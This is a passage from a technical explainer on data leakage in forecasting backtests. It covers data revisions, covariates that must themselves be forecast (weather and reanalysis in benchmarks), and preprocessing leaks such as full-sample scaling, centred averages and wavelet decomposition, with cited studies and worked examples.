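| Linear regression, revised | 1.13% | 1.02% |
| Neural network, available at the time | 0.71% | 1.21% |
| Linear regression, available at the time | 1.34% | 1.75% |

An investor would have picked the network based on revised data but the regression based on real-time data. Squared error would have been a safer guide here, because the regression had lower squared error on both kinds of data at almost every maturity.

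### COVID-19 indicators

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, forecast case rates 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 US hospital regions between June and December 2020. Their basic model used only the region's case rate on the day of the forecast, a week earlier and two weeks earlier. They then added one outside indicator at a time, such as a symptom survey or insurance claims, with the same three lags. For each forecast date, they fitted the models to the previous 21 days of data, using the version available on that date. They then repeated the exercise with finalized data.

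The models appeared as much as 10% better on finalized data, which is a lot compared with their advantage over a simple forecast that cases would stay where they were. On the data available at the time, their errors were at best about 20% smaller than that forecast's, and about 10% smaller at the longest horizons.

Two of the indicators measured the percentage of outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms. One used claims handled by Change Healthcare, a US health-data company, and the other used claims from other health-system partners. On finalized data, the two performed very similarly, and the Change Healthcare indicator easily beat the basic model. On the data available at the time, it did only about as well as the basic model, while the other indicator kept its advantage. McDonald and colleagues attribute this to heavier backfill in the Change Healthcare data. A health department choosing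 between the two feeds could not have seen this difference in finalized data.

The Change Healthcare indicator looked better when McDonald and colleagues averaged the scores in a way that gives less weight to extreme errors, so a limited number of very bad forecasts probably did much of the harm to its average score. The indicator also stayed close to the best ones at predicting whether cases would rise by at least 25% in a week.

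McDonald and colleagues treated one indicator less strictly, Google's index of searches for loss of smell or taste. Google began publishing the index only in September 2020, and for the rest of that year it arrived at least a week late. They used its final values without any delay, arguing that Google had no reason to revise them and could in principle publish them faster. This was also the only indicator that beat the basic model, on average, while cases were rising. The finding suggests what a faster search feed could add, but forecasters in 2020 could not have achieved that result.

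### Influenza and dengue

Flu forecasters in the United States predict the percentage of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes weekly and then revises. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018) tested one model on six seasons, nationally and in ten regions. The model was run with the finalized data, with the data as first available, and with the available data plus a simulation of the revisions likely to follow.

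Finalized data gave equal or better scores for every target and every week of the season. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They were larger for forecasts of the week the season starts, the week it peaks and the height of the peak.

Finalized data can improve a forecast's score because a small revision can change which week was the peak. Suppose that by March the reports show 5.1% in week 6 and 5.0% in week 7, and flu is now declining. A model that treats these numbers as fixed will give week 6 a probability of nearly 100%. If late reports then raise week 7 to 5.2%, the model has given almost no probability to the true answer, and its score, the logarithm of that probability, will be very low. A model given finalized data cannot make this mistake. Simulating the revisions narrowed the gap in scores between real-time and finalized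 data, mostly because the model no longer gave near-certain probabilities to events that later reports could change.

Brooks and colleagues trained the model for each test season on all the other seasons, including later ones. All three versions therefore used some later data, which affects their scores more than the comparison between them.

Rangarajan, Mody and Marathe (2019), in *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends*, estimated the current week's national flu figure from past figures, web searches and health records, from July 2013 to February 2015. Their score is the typical probability that the model gave to values within about half a percentage point of the truth. It was 0.98 on revised data and 0.95 on the data available at the time. The difference looks minor, but they also report three separate weeks, chosen to show a range of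 scores:

| Week of forecast | Probability near the truth, revised data | Probability near the truth, data available at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2013 | 95% | 69% |
| 14 March 2014 | 99% | 99% |
| 20 December 2014 | 97% | 87% |

An average over the whole period can therefore hide weeks in which revisions mattered a great deal.

Rangarajan and colleagues also forecast dengue in Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. Averaged over the countries and three measures of error, their method had 18% lower error than a leading method that also uses web searches. They did not repeat this test with the case counts available when each forecast would have been made, so it is unclear how much of that improvement health agencies would have seen. Corrections to case counts could affect one method more than the other, as they did with the two claims indicators.

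### Choosing finalized data on purpose

Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) knew about these problems but used finalized data in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* because they wanted to test the covariate under ideal conditions. They tested whether case counts help to forecast hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. For every past Monday, they gave the models the figures as they stood on 26 July 2022, including one to three days of data that would not yet have arrived by that Monday.

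Adding case counts did not consistently improve forecasts of hospital admissions. Counts dated by when the health agency reported them made little difference. Counts dated by when people took the test helped in many weeks but failed badly at the peak of the Omicron wave. On 3 January 2022, the model with test-date counts predicted 1,559 daily admissions in Massachusetts for 31 January, while the model without case counts predicted 441. The actual number was 198.

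Reich and colleagues reason that if a covariate does not help when its final values are available immediately, it is even less likely to help in practice. But if case counts had improved the forecasts, that result would not have shown whether they would still do so with incomplete data. Finalized data also can't show which way of dating cases is better, since revisions affect counts by test date more.

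There is a weakness even in the direction that works, because the comparison model also had finalized data. Hospital admissions are subject to revision too, and a covariate can be most useful when the latest values of the target are missing or unreliable. Suppose the errors in a test came out as follows:

| Model | Error on finalized data | Error on data available at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Past admissions only | 0.90 | 1.00 |
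| Past admissions and case counts | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Improvement from case counts | 2% | 5% |

In this example, finalized data makes both models look more accurate than they would be in real time, but it understates the value of the covariate. Measuring how much revisions change a covariate's apparent value therefore takes four runs, with and without the covariate on both revised and real-time data. Comparing the full model on the two datasets measures only the change in that model's apparent accuracy.

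### Economic growth and exchange rates

The best-known early warning about revised covariates comes from *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1991), which tested the US index of leading indicators, a combination of series that tend to turn before the economy does. With the values published at the time of each forecast, the index predicted output substantially worse than earlier tests on revised data had suggested. The index was especially open to hindsight because its compilers had changed its components and weights over the years and then recalculated its history, so the revised index could leave out a component that had missed a recession.

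Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, found that the choice of data vintage matters for some forecasting questions and not for others. Errors measured on the latest vintage can be deceptively small, so it is unfair to compare a new model tested on revised data with forecasts issued at the time.

Switching from real-time to final data can change the size of forecast errors more than it changes the ranking of covariates. *Should Forecasters Use Real-Time Data to Evaluate Leading Indicator Models for GDP Prediction?* (Heinisch and Scheufele, 2019) compares surveys with industrial production and orders as covariates for German GDP. The choice between final and real-time data had minimal effects on the models' relative performance. However, final data could understate the weight surveys deserved when combined with production data, because production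 figures gain from later corrections while surveys change little after publication.

Revised data can make a covariate look either more or less useful for forecasting financial targets than it was in real time. Ghysels and colleagues cite Guo, who argued that the ratio of consumption to wealth, which had seemed to predict stock returns, has negligible predictive power in real time. They also cite Molodtsova, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, who could predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark with real-time data but not with revised data. One plausible reason is that central banks and currency traders reacted to the published figures, including errors that agencies later removed.

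### Financial databases that change after the fact

Past records of analysts' recommendations to buy or sell a share can change, even though each recommendation is a dated statement. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven downloads, made between 2000 and 2007, of a widely used database of recommendations. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matching records differed from one download to the next. Some recommendations had changed, some records had appeared or disappeared, and some had lost the analyst's name.

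These changes to the recommendation records were not random; they clustered by analyst reputation, brokerage size and the boldness of the recommendation. They affected backtests of how profitable it was to follow recommendations, and of whether analysts who had picked shares well continued to do so. Truncating the file at the decision date does not remove the altered records, because they keep their original dates.

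The Fama–French factors, which are widely used in finance research, have a similar problem. They are published series of returns on groups of shares, such as small companies relative to large ones. Akey, Robertson and Simutin, in *Noisy Factors*, found that the returns for the same past months differ substantially depending on the download date, and that revisions to the underlying share data leave a large part of the differences unexplained. Market prices are rarely revised, but a series computed from them can change whenever the method does.

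### What makes the effect large

The earlier condition for a leak to reduce squared error was ρ > k/2, where ρ is the correlation between the honest forecast's errors and the leak's changes to the forecast, and k is the size of those changes relative to the errors. When the condition holds, the leak reduces the squared error by a fraction

2ρk − k²,

which is never more than ρ². A reduction of 10% therefore needs a correlation of at least 0.32. In the bond study, moving from real-time to revised data reduced the squared error for two-year notes from 0.98 to 0.87 of the benchmark, or by 11%, so the correlation must have been at least about a third. A revision that has nothing to do with the forecast's errors cannot flatter a covariate, however large it is.

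Large effects are therefore most likely when the target responds to the same news as the revision. Bond returns do, because investors learn about the economy while they hold the bond. Seasonal adjustment and changes of definition can create the same link if agencies use data from the forecast period to make them. Whether the revisions are news or noise also matters, because it determines how much of the gap refitting can close.

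The size of revisions matters most for the values the model gives weight to. Insurance claims change for weeks, and the models in the COVID-19 study used the newest value. The symptom survey in the same study rarely changed after publication, so revised data could make it look only slightly better. The effect should also be small for British electricity demand, where revisions are a few tenths of a percent. Averaging many series reduces revision error only if their revisions are largely independent. In Ghysels and colleagues' data, three common components explained 23% of the variation in revisions across the 68 series, so some of the revision error remained after averaging.

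The effect of revised data also depends on the metric. Revisions that barely change the average error can determine whether a model predicts the right peak week, or whether a series crosses a threshold that triggers an action.

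## Covariates whose future values must themselves be forecast

A model that relates electricity demand to the same day's temperature needs a temperature for tomorrow to forecast tomorrow's demand. Publication dates and vintages cannot provide it, because no version of the value exists at decision time. A backtest can hide this problem because the archive contains the temperature that later occurred.

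### Which covariates need forecasting

The retailer's covariates fall into three groups, according to what the planners can know about the target week on the Monday.

| Group | Examples | What the planners can use |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Holidays, contracted prices, the current promotions plan | The value itself |
| Open to forecasting | Temperature, wind, rain | A forecast issued before the decision |
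| Known only up to now | Consumer confidence, web searches, official retail sales | Past values |

Whether a covariate's future value can be used depends on the horizon as well as the variable. The retailer's contract fixes its coffee price through December but not for January. Weather forecasts also become less useful at longer horizons. *Impact of Employing Weather Forecast Data as Input* (2024) compared archived forecasts from two weather services, issued up to 15 days ahead, with measurements at one station. For average humidity, R² fell below 0.4 at five days and below zero at eight, so the forecasts did worse than a constant equal to the average. The retailer's target week lies seven to 13 days after the decision, so a humidity forecast would be close to useless.

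Planners could forecast consumer confidence themselves. Giles notes that forecasters often predict covariates with simple models of each series' own past, and that this can be a major source of error. A covariate forecast also adds no information if it is computed only from data that the main model already has. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) tested forecasting a covariate and the target together from their histories, then feeding the covariate forecast back into the same model as if it were known. The second step receives no new observations, so any gain must come from better use of the old ones. Weather forecasts can add information because a weather service has satellite and pressure data that a demand forecaster lacks.

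### What ex ante and ex post tests measure

An *ex ante* test uses forecasts of the covariate values that were unknown at decision time, while an *ex post* test uses the values that later occurred. Both withhold the target's outcome, and a careful ex post test also fits the model only to data from before the decision.

The ex ante error reflects the performance of the whole system, including the weather service. The ex post error is the error that would remain if the weather forecasts were perfect. An analyst can legitimately report an ex post error if it is labeled as such, but presenting it as the accuracy to expect in use leaks the future weather into the test.

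Suppose that on winter days demand rises by 50 MW for each degree that the temperature falls. With observed temperatures, the model has a typical error of 100 MW. The day-ahead temperature forecast has a typical error of 2 degrees, which moves the demand forecast by 50 × 2 = 100 MW. (All of these are root-mean-square errors.) If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

E² = 100² + (50 × 2)² = 20,000, so E ≈ 141 MW.

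The error is 100 MW in the ex post test but 141 MW for the operator. Fifty megawatts per degree is modest for a large utility. According to *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025), which tested forecasts for Hydro-Québec in Canada, a one-degree error can mean hundreds of megawatts.

A missed cold front could violate the assumption that the two errors are independent. The front makes the day colder than forecast, and its wind may raise heating demand further than the temperature alone would suggest, so both errors would make the demand forecast too low. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the total error would be 173 MW. With a correlation of −0.5, it would be 100 MW, and the ex post test would give the correct error only by coincidence.

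### Training on observed weather or on archived forecasts

The model in the example learned its weight of 50 MW per degree from observed temperatures. That weight is correct for the real temperature but can be too large for a forecast, because part of any unusual forecast is error.

Suppose the temperature typically differs from its seasonal normal by 4 degrees, and the forecast equals the actual temperature plus an unrelated error of typical size s. A regression of demand on archived forecasts then gives a weight of

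50 × 16 / (16 + s²),

where 16 is the variance of the temperature itself. The worse the forecasts have been, the less weight they get. The table compares the two ways of training, with errors in MW.

| Typical temperature forecast error | Weight from archived forecasts (MW per degree) | Live error, trained on archived forecasts | Live error, trained on observed temperatures | Live error, no temperature |
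|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 47 | 111 | 112 | 224 |
| 2 degrees | 40 | 134 | 141 | 224 |
| 4 degrees | 25 | 173 | 224 | 224 |

If the day-ahead temperature forecast is good, it makes little difference whether the model is trained on observed or forecast temperatures. When forecast errors are 4 degrees, a model trained on observed temperatures does no better than one that ignores temperature, even though the forecasts still contain useful information.

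The calculation treats forecast errors as noise, in the sense used earlier for data revisions. But a weather service may already move its forecasts toward the seasonal normal when it is uncertain. The errors are then news, the correct weight is 50 at every horizon, and both ways of training lead to the same model. A regression on archived forecasts estimates the right weight in either case, so the forecaster does not need to know which one applies.

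Training on archived forecasts works only if they resemble the live ones. A weight learned from one-day-ahead forecasts is too large for five-day-ahead ones. In *EnergyBench*, a live test of electricity forecasts, Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir (2026) build the weather inputs for each of the last 28 training days from the runs available at that day's deadline. They also include the differences between three weather models as inputs, so that a forecasting model can learn to rely less on the weather when the three differ. Two of the competing models train on two years of data, and the archive does not keep individual runs for part of that period, so their weather inputs are forecasts with the same lead time to the nearest day, though not always from the same run.

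Archives of forecasts are often short, while weather measurements go back decades. Old forecasts also come from older weather models, so they can make today's forecasts look less reliable than they are. One compromise is to estimate how demand responds to temperature from the long observed record, and to use the shorter archive only to estimate how far to shrink each forecast toward normal. In the example with 2-degree errors, the forecaster would multiply the forecast departure from normal by 0.8, then multiply the result by 50 MW per degree.

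### How large the gap is

In *Forecasting residential gas demand*, Fabbiani, Marziali and De Nicolao (2019) trained and tested five models of Italian household gas demand on observed temperatures, then retrained and retested them on archived day-ahead temperature forecasts. The table compares the root-mean-square errors for 2015 to 2017, in millions of cubic metres.

| Model | Observed temperatures | Forecast temperatures | Increase |
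|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.65 | 4.04 | 11% |
| Gaussian process | 3.71 | 4.15 | 12% |
| Torus model (sine waves plus temperature) | 4.05 | 4.60 | 14% |
| Ridge regression | 4.16 | 4.42 | 6% |
| Nearest neighbors | 8.07 | 8.11 | 0.5% |

Errors in the temperature forecasts accounted for about 18% of the neural network's squared error, even though the forecasts were very good, with a typical error of a quarter of a degree for the daily average over northern Italy. These errors barely affected the nearest-neighbor model's accuracy because its own errors were so large.

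Fabbiani and colleagues also predicted the increase in advance. Their formula is the same as the one in the electricity example, except that temperature counts only on days below 18 degrees, when households turn on the heating. The formula gave 4.19 for the neural network, close to the measured 4.04.

The torus model beat ridge regression when both used observed temperatures but lost when both used forecast temperatures. Most of that reversal came from 2015, when switching to forecasts raised the torus model's error from 4.21 to 5.40. In 2017 the torus model beat ridge regression with either input.

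Where demand hardly depends on the weather, using observed instead of forecast weather makes almost no difference to accuracy. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018) studied the local networks that supply small groups of customers. Temperature forecasts were over 80% less accurate four days ahead than one day ahead, but using them instead of observed temperatures changed demand forecast accuracy by at most 1.7%. Several methods were more accurate without temperature. *Weather Forecasting Error in Solar Energy Forecasting* (2017) also found little difference in accuracy between using observed and archived forecast weather to predict solar power, and concluded that a well-designed model can cope with considerable errors in its weather inputs.

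*Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) found only three papers that used weather forecasts as inputs, and expected the accuracy reported by the rest to be too optimistic.

A team without a forecast archive can at least add artificial errors to the observed values. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) measured the typical error of a simple time-series model for each covariate and added random noise in proportion to it, only when the models made their forecasts. The table shows the average percentage error in day-ahead demand forecasts for one North American utility, where temperature was the only weather input. Chronos-2 is a pretrained Amazon model given extra training on the utility's data, and TimesNet is a neural network trained on that data alone.

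| Future temperatures | Chronos-2 | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.69% | 3.14% |
| Exact | 1.99% | 2.24% |
| Noise half the typical error | 2.21% | 2.32% |
| Noise equal to the typical error | 2.58% | 2.47% |
| Noise five times the typical error | 5.62% | 5.33% |

With exact temperatures, Chronos-2 has a lower error than TimesNet, and future temperatures appear to cut its error by 26%. With noise equal to the typical temperature forecast error, they cut it by only 4%, and TimesNet has the lower error. With the largest noise, both models do far worse than they would with no future temperatures, as happens when a model that learned to rely on an accurate input receives a bad one.

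Kaljevic and colleagues acknowledge that their noise is independent from hour to hour, unlike real weather errors. If a real forecast is 2 degrees too warm at noon, it is probably too warm at one o'clock as well. A model can reduce independent noise by averaging neighboring hours, but averaging doesn't remove an error that lasts all day, so this test may make models that smooth look better than they are.

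### Why reanalysis is not a forecast archive

Researchers who need past weather for many places often use a *reanalysis*, which *Renewable Generation Data for European Energy System Analysis* (2021) describes as a long-term weather record made by combining a weather model with historical observations. The best-known one is ERA5, from the European weather centre ECMWF. Its value for 15:00 on a given day draws on measurements made at about 15:00, including some made later, that were not available to a forecast from the previous morning. ERA5 is easy to mistake for a set of old forecasts because it has a value for every hour and every place on a grid.

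Sheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made this substitution deliberately in *R2Energy*, a benchmark with 10.7 million hourly records from 902 wind and solar stations in four Chinese provinces. They give each model reanalysis data for the hours it has to forecast instead of a weather forecast. They call this a "perfect prognosis" and use it to test how well a model turns weather into power without the noise of errors in the weather forecast. They also call the benchmark leakage-free, because every model gets the same future inputs and the test period comes after the training period. By the definition used here it does leak, since nobody could have had those inputs when forecasting. Alfalah considers the design appropriate for comparing models but notes that it sets publication timing aside.

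The results show signs of the substitution. Real weather forecasts get less accurate at longer horizons, as the humidity forecasts did, but the GRU, one of the best models in the benchmark, had average errors between 2% lower and 6% higher over a 72-hour horizon than over a 24-hour horizon, depending on the data set.

The benchmark's findings on extreme weather probably depend most on its use of reanalysis data instead of weather forecasts. During rainstorms at wind farms in Anhui province, the GRU's error was 41% lower than that of a simple power-curve calculation. Sheng and colleagues attribute the GRU's general strength partly to taking in the weather at each hour, which keeps its forecast anchored. Reanalysis data give the model the storm's actual arrival time. If a real forecast put the storm three hours late, the same anchoring would make the power forecast three hours late too. The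 benchmark therefore shows which models convert storm weather into power well, but not which ones an operator should rely on before a storm.

### What "known future" means in model benchmarks

Time-series foundation models are pretrained on many series so that they can forecast a new one without further fitting. Several recent models accept "known-future" covariates, whose values continue past the decision time. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on one such model, defines them as covariates observed over both the history and the horizon. This definition suits a holiday calendar, but applying it to weather makes the test ex post, because future weather can't be observed at decision time. In the report's benchmark of electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, the model receives the temperature that actually occurred.

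A model can exploit any information about the target that leaks through a covariate's future values. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) tested Chronos-2 on random walks, which are unpredictable by construction, and gave it a copy of the target as a future covariate. The forecasts were almost perfect.

The most prominent benchmark with covariates is *fev-bench*, by Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025). Of its 100 forecasting tasks, 30 include covariates labelled as known, and these are a mixture:

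| Tasks | "Known" covariates | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | Promotions and similar plans | Mostly known in advance, if the plan did not change |
| Electricity prices | Day-ahead forecasts of demand and generation | Real forecasts |
| Electricity demand in Europe | Weather from Renewables.ninja | Reconstructed past weather |
| Solar power | Temperature, wind speed, rain over the past hour | Later observations |
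| Air quality | Temperature and humidity | Later observations |

The air-quality row is the hardest to defend. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) uses the same covariates and forecasts 14 days ahead, so its models receive the exact humidity two weeks in advance, even though humidity forecasts in the station study had lost all value by day eight.

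Alfalah points out that even for the electricity price tasks, the original benchmark does not check whether each forecast came out before the auction closed. Genov and colleagues report that several price studies use official European wind and solar forecasts that come out hours after the auction.

Covariates help on these tasks. Meyer and colleagues found that known-future covariates raised their model's skill by 6.3 percentage points across the 30 tasks, where skill is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of a forecast that repeats last season's values. Shchur and colleagues found a similar gain for Chronos-2, from 40.9% to 47.0%, on the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time. Both averages mix real covariate forecasts with values observed later, so they don't show how much a company that has to buy its weather forecasts would gain. The benchmark's leakage rules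 cover overlap between its data and the models' pretraining data, not this problem.

Other tests use real forecasts. Genov and colleagues note that the wind and solar tracks of the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition gave every team ECMWF forecasts, and that FETS, a recent collection of 54 energy data sets, supplies archived forecasts. *LightGTS-Cov* (2026) relies mainly on electricity price tasks for its public tests but adds two industrial trials with weather forecasts as inputs. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) assumes perfect weather forecasts for its main results on two German heating networks, but it states this assumption and includes a separate test with archived forecasts.

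*EnergyBench* prevents leakage from future observations by running live. Each day at 11:30, half an hour before the European day-ahead auction closes, it freezes the latest usable forecasts from three weather models and gives them to every competing model. Over the first 32 days, covariates cut the errors of ten foundation models by 37–51%, and by 64–73% for wind. Those days were all in one autumn, and the price models also received fuel costs and a demand forecast. Even so, the models achieved these large gains without future observations, so covariates can still help when real forecasts replace observed weather.

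### When an ex post test is the right one

An operator with a live error of 141 MW has to decide whether to improve the demand model or buy better weather forecasts. Only an ex post test, which reruns the model with observed temperatures, can separate the two sources of error. Here the rerun gives an error of 100 MW, so each source causes about half of the squared error.

Ex post tests also suit what-if forecasts. A grid planner may want to know how much power a region would need at −10 degrees. The temperature is then an assumption, so the planner needs to know how accurate the model is when that assumption holds. The best evidence is the model's error on past cold days when it is given the temperatures that occurred.

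An ex post test can also give an early warning with little effort, because a covariate that does not help when its true future values are used is unlikely to help when those values are forecast. Reich and colleagues used this reasoning when they tested COVID-19 case counts on finalized data.

Ex post errors can lead a team to choose the wrong model. Suppose a new demand model cuts the ex post error from 100 to 80 MW, a 20% improvement. With 2-degree errors in the temperature forecast, the live error falls only 9%, from 141 to 128 MW. Another model might reach 90 MW ex post by responding more strongly to temperature, at 70 MW per degree instead of 50. It beats the original model in the ex post test, but its live error is higher, at 166 MW.

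Ex post tests also make forecasts look too certain. If errors are normally distributed, a test error of 100 MW gives a 90% range of about ±164 MW. But the live error is 141 MW, so an operator who sized reserves by that range would find demand outside it on about one day in four instead of one in ten.

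## Leakage introduced by processing the data

Even if the planners collect only values that were public on each Monday, they can still leak later information when they clean and transform the data. For example, if the code subtracts a column's average over all 104 weeks from every row, each row before week 104 contains information from later weeks but keeps its original date. A timestamp check will miss this, but rerunning the code on a shortened file can expose it.

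The damage from this leakage depends largely on how much weight later values get in each row. An average over 104 weeks gives next week a weight of about 1%, while a three-week average centred on this week gives it a weight of a third.

### Scaling

Many models work better when their inputs have similar ranges, so analysts subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If they compute these two numbers from the whole file, the scaled training rows depend on data from the test weeks.

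Suppose the planners train on 78 weeks and test on 26. If a covariate varies independently around a constant level, the mean of all 104 weeks will typically differ from the mean of the first 78 by about 0.06 standard deviations. If the covariate instead rises by one unit a week from 1, the two means are 52.5 and 39.5, which differ by 0.58 of the training weeks' standard deviation. To use only past data, the planners would compute the mean and standard deviation on the training weeks, apply them unchanged to the test weeks, and recompute them whenever they refit the model.

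Full-sample scaling is often harmless, as many analysts assume. Roth measured an effect on AUC of only 0.005 with 50 rows, and almost none with 200 or more. For ordinary linear regression with an intercept, and for decision trees, the effect is exactly zero if every row is scaled with the same two constants, because the fitted model adjusts to any change of units. For other models, the effect should be small when the series has no trend and there are many rows for each variable.

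*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) examines the bias caused by preprocessing all the data before cross-validation. In its examples, the bias shrank to zero as rows were added to a fixed number of variables, but with few rows it could be large and make a model look better or worse than it was. Rescaling five variables on all the data before a penalized regression made the model look slightly worse than it was. With 20 to 25 training rows, using all the data to select the eight most variable of 100 columns made a useful model look worse than always predicting zero.

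Full-sample scaling is more dangerous when each unit has its own constants. Suppose two stores each sell 100 units this week, and by the end of the data the first sells 200 and the second sells 50. If the analyst scales each store's sales to run from 0 to 1, this week's sales become 0 for the growing store and 1 for the shrinking one. A model trained on many stores will learn that low scaled values come before growth, and this pattern will also hold in the backtest. In live use, nobody knows a store's future maximum, so the pattern disappears.

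A fixed trading rule can also leak future data if it uses a full-sample average. Suppose a share price goes 100, 110, 120, 130, 140. The full-sample average is 120, so a rule that buys below-average prices would buy at 110 on the second day, before the price rises to 140. The average known that day was 105, so the rule would not have bought.

Forthman, Gluck and Kurnaz (2026) describe their design in *Snow Changes Drought Characterization but Not Drought Predictability* as leakage-free, but they scale their drought index on the full record. For each calendar month, they fit a distribution to rainfall totals from 1953 to 2026, so the index for 1990 depends slightly on rain that fell in 2026. The effect is probably small because each distribution is fitted to more than 70 years of data.

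### Search indices and the peak of the query window

Google Trends reports how often people search for a term as a number from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest point in the period the user requested. A later peak therefore lowers every earlier number. Suppose searches for a toy, in arbitrary units, were 20, 25, 30 and 25 in the four weeks of October and jumped to 100 in late November:

| Week in October | Searches | Downloaded on 1 November | Downloaded in December |
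|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 67 | 20 |
| Second | 25 | 83 | 25 |
| Third | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Fourth | 25 | 83 | 25 |

If a retailer compares many toys using the December download, toys with low October numbers will tend to do well in November. This is because each toy's numbers are scaled by its maximum over the window, so a high November peak lowers the October numbers. Scaling each store by its own maximum causes the same leak.

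With a single search term and a single download, the scaling multiplies the whole column by one constant, and a linear model can compensate by adjusting its weight. But if the planners train on the December download and keep the weights fixed in live use, a new search record the next year will shrink all the numbers in later downloads, and the model will respond too weakly.

The safest replacement is to request a separate window for each past Monday, ending before that Monday, and to store each download. Ratios within one window also work, because the fourth week is 83% of the third in both columns. But Google rounds to whole numbers, so ratios become unreliable when a large later peak scales the early weeks down to 1 or 2.

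### Averages, trends and seasonal adjustment

Elder found a centred three-day average in an investment system. Such an average leaks the next value almost perfectly, because anyone who also has the current and previous values can solve for it. For example, if a weekly series is 50 last week, 50 this week and 80 next week, the centred average for this week is 60, and next week's value is 3 × 60 − 50 − 50 = 80. Averaging the latest three weeks instead avoids the leak and still gives a smooth series, but it reacts later to turning points.

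Trend lines can leak later data in the same way, over longer spans. Economists often measure how far output is above or below trend, and the popular Hodrick–Prescott filter computes each point of the trend from the whole series. The same effect occurs with a straight-line trend. Suppose output is 100, 102, 104, 102 and 100. A line fitted to all five values is flat at 101.6, so the third value is 2.4 above trend, which appears to predict the fall that follows. A line fitted to only the first three values passes through all of them, so the gap measured at the time would have been zero. The forecaster should refit the trend at each decision time and keep only its last point.

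Seasonal adjustment removes the usual pattern of the year, such as the December rise in retail sales. Agencies also use later months to estimate that pattern, so they update the seasonal factors every year, as Ghysels and colleagues note. Suppose December sales were 1.2 times the monthly average in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and 1.5 times in 2025. At the end of 2024, an analyst would average the first three years and get a December factor of 1.2. Averaging all four years gives 1.275, which adjusts December 2024 sales of 120 to 94 instead of 100. A model trained on the adjusted data could learn that a weak December comes before a strong one, even though the 2024 figure is low only because the 2025 sales raised the factor.

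A forecaster can use an adjusted series from a vintage published before the decision, because the agency had only past data when it made the adjustment. A forecaster without vintages can start from unadjusted figures and estimate the adjustment factors from earlier years. Within a vintage, the older months have been adjusted using data from later months, which are not yet available for the newest month. Building each training row from the vintage of its own date, as Koenig and colleagues recommend for revisions, avoids this mismatch.

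Lagged values can also leak future data when a forecast covers many steps. A common baseline for hourly data repeats the value from 24 hours earlier. In a two-week forecast, this uses observed values only for the first day, because from the second day on, "24 hours earlier" falls inside the forecast period. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) reports an indexing error of this kind that made 93% of the baseline's outputs copies of future values and, on one data set, changed the baseline's score from +6% to −15%. The correct version repeats the last observed day throughout.

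### Splitting a series into components

Hydrologists often use wavelets or similar methods to split a river's flow record into slow and fast components, which they give to a machine-learning model. They do this to replace one irregular series with several smoother ones. Many studies split the whole record this way before dividing it into training and test periods.

The Haar wavelet, the simplest wavelet, shows how a decomposition can leak future values. One way to apply it replaces each month's flow with two components: half the sum of this month's and next month's flows, and half of this month's flow minus next month's. If the flow is 10 this month and 30 next month, the components are 20 and −10. Adding them gives this month's flow, 10, but subtracting the second from the first gives next month's flow, 30. The past-only version pairs each month with the previous one.

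More elaborate methods leak future values less visibly. Nikseresht (2025, *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning*) proves that when a wavelet method that adapts to each series uses the full sample, its components depend on future values. Zuo, Luo and colleagues (2020, *Two-stage variational mode decomposition and support vector regression for streamflow forecasting*) decomposed 791 months of flow on China's Wei River, then added one month and repeated the decomposition. The component values near the end of the original record changed completely, although the flows in those months were the same.

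These leaks can reverse a study's conclusion. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2015) tested six component-based models of monthly streamflow. The six beat the plain models when the researchers split the whole record into components in advance, but lost to them when the researchers split only the data known at each forecast. Du, Zhao and Lei (2017), in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform*, reached a similar conclusion about two common methods through experiments and a mathematical argument. Forthman and colleagues cite later work by Quilty and Adamowski, who found that the mistake had produced many models unusable for real forecasts.

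The replacement is to repeat the split at every decision time:

1. Take the series up to the decision and split it into components.
2. Keep the last few values of each component as that row's inputs.
3. Add the next observation and start again.

*Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) decomposes electricity demand using only the data available at each forecast time, and calls this walk-forward decomposition. *VMDNet* (2025) decomposes each input window separately, which has the same effect. Decomposition is less accurate at the end of the available data, where there are no later values to use, so the most recent component values, which matter most, are the least reliable.

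To save computation, some researchers decompose the whole training period at once and work step by step only in the test period. This creates training–serving skew, because most training rows come from the middle of a record, with data on both sides, while every test row comes from the edge, with no later data. Zuo and colleagues reduce the mismatch by mixing some edge rows into the training data.

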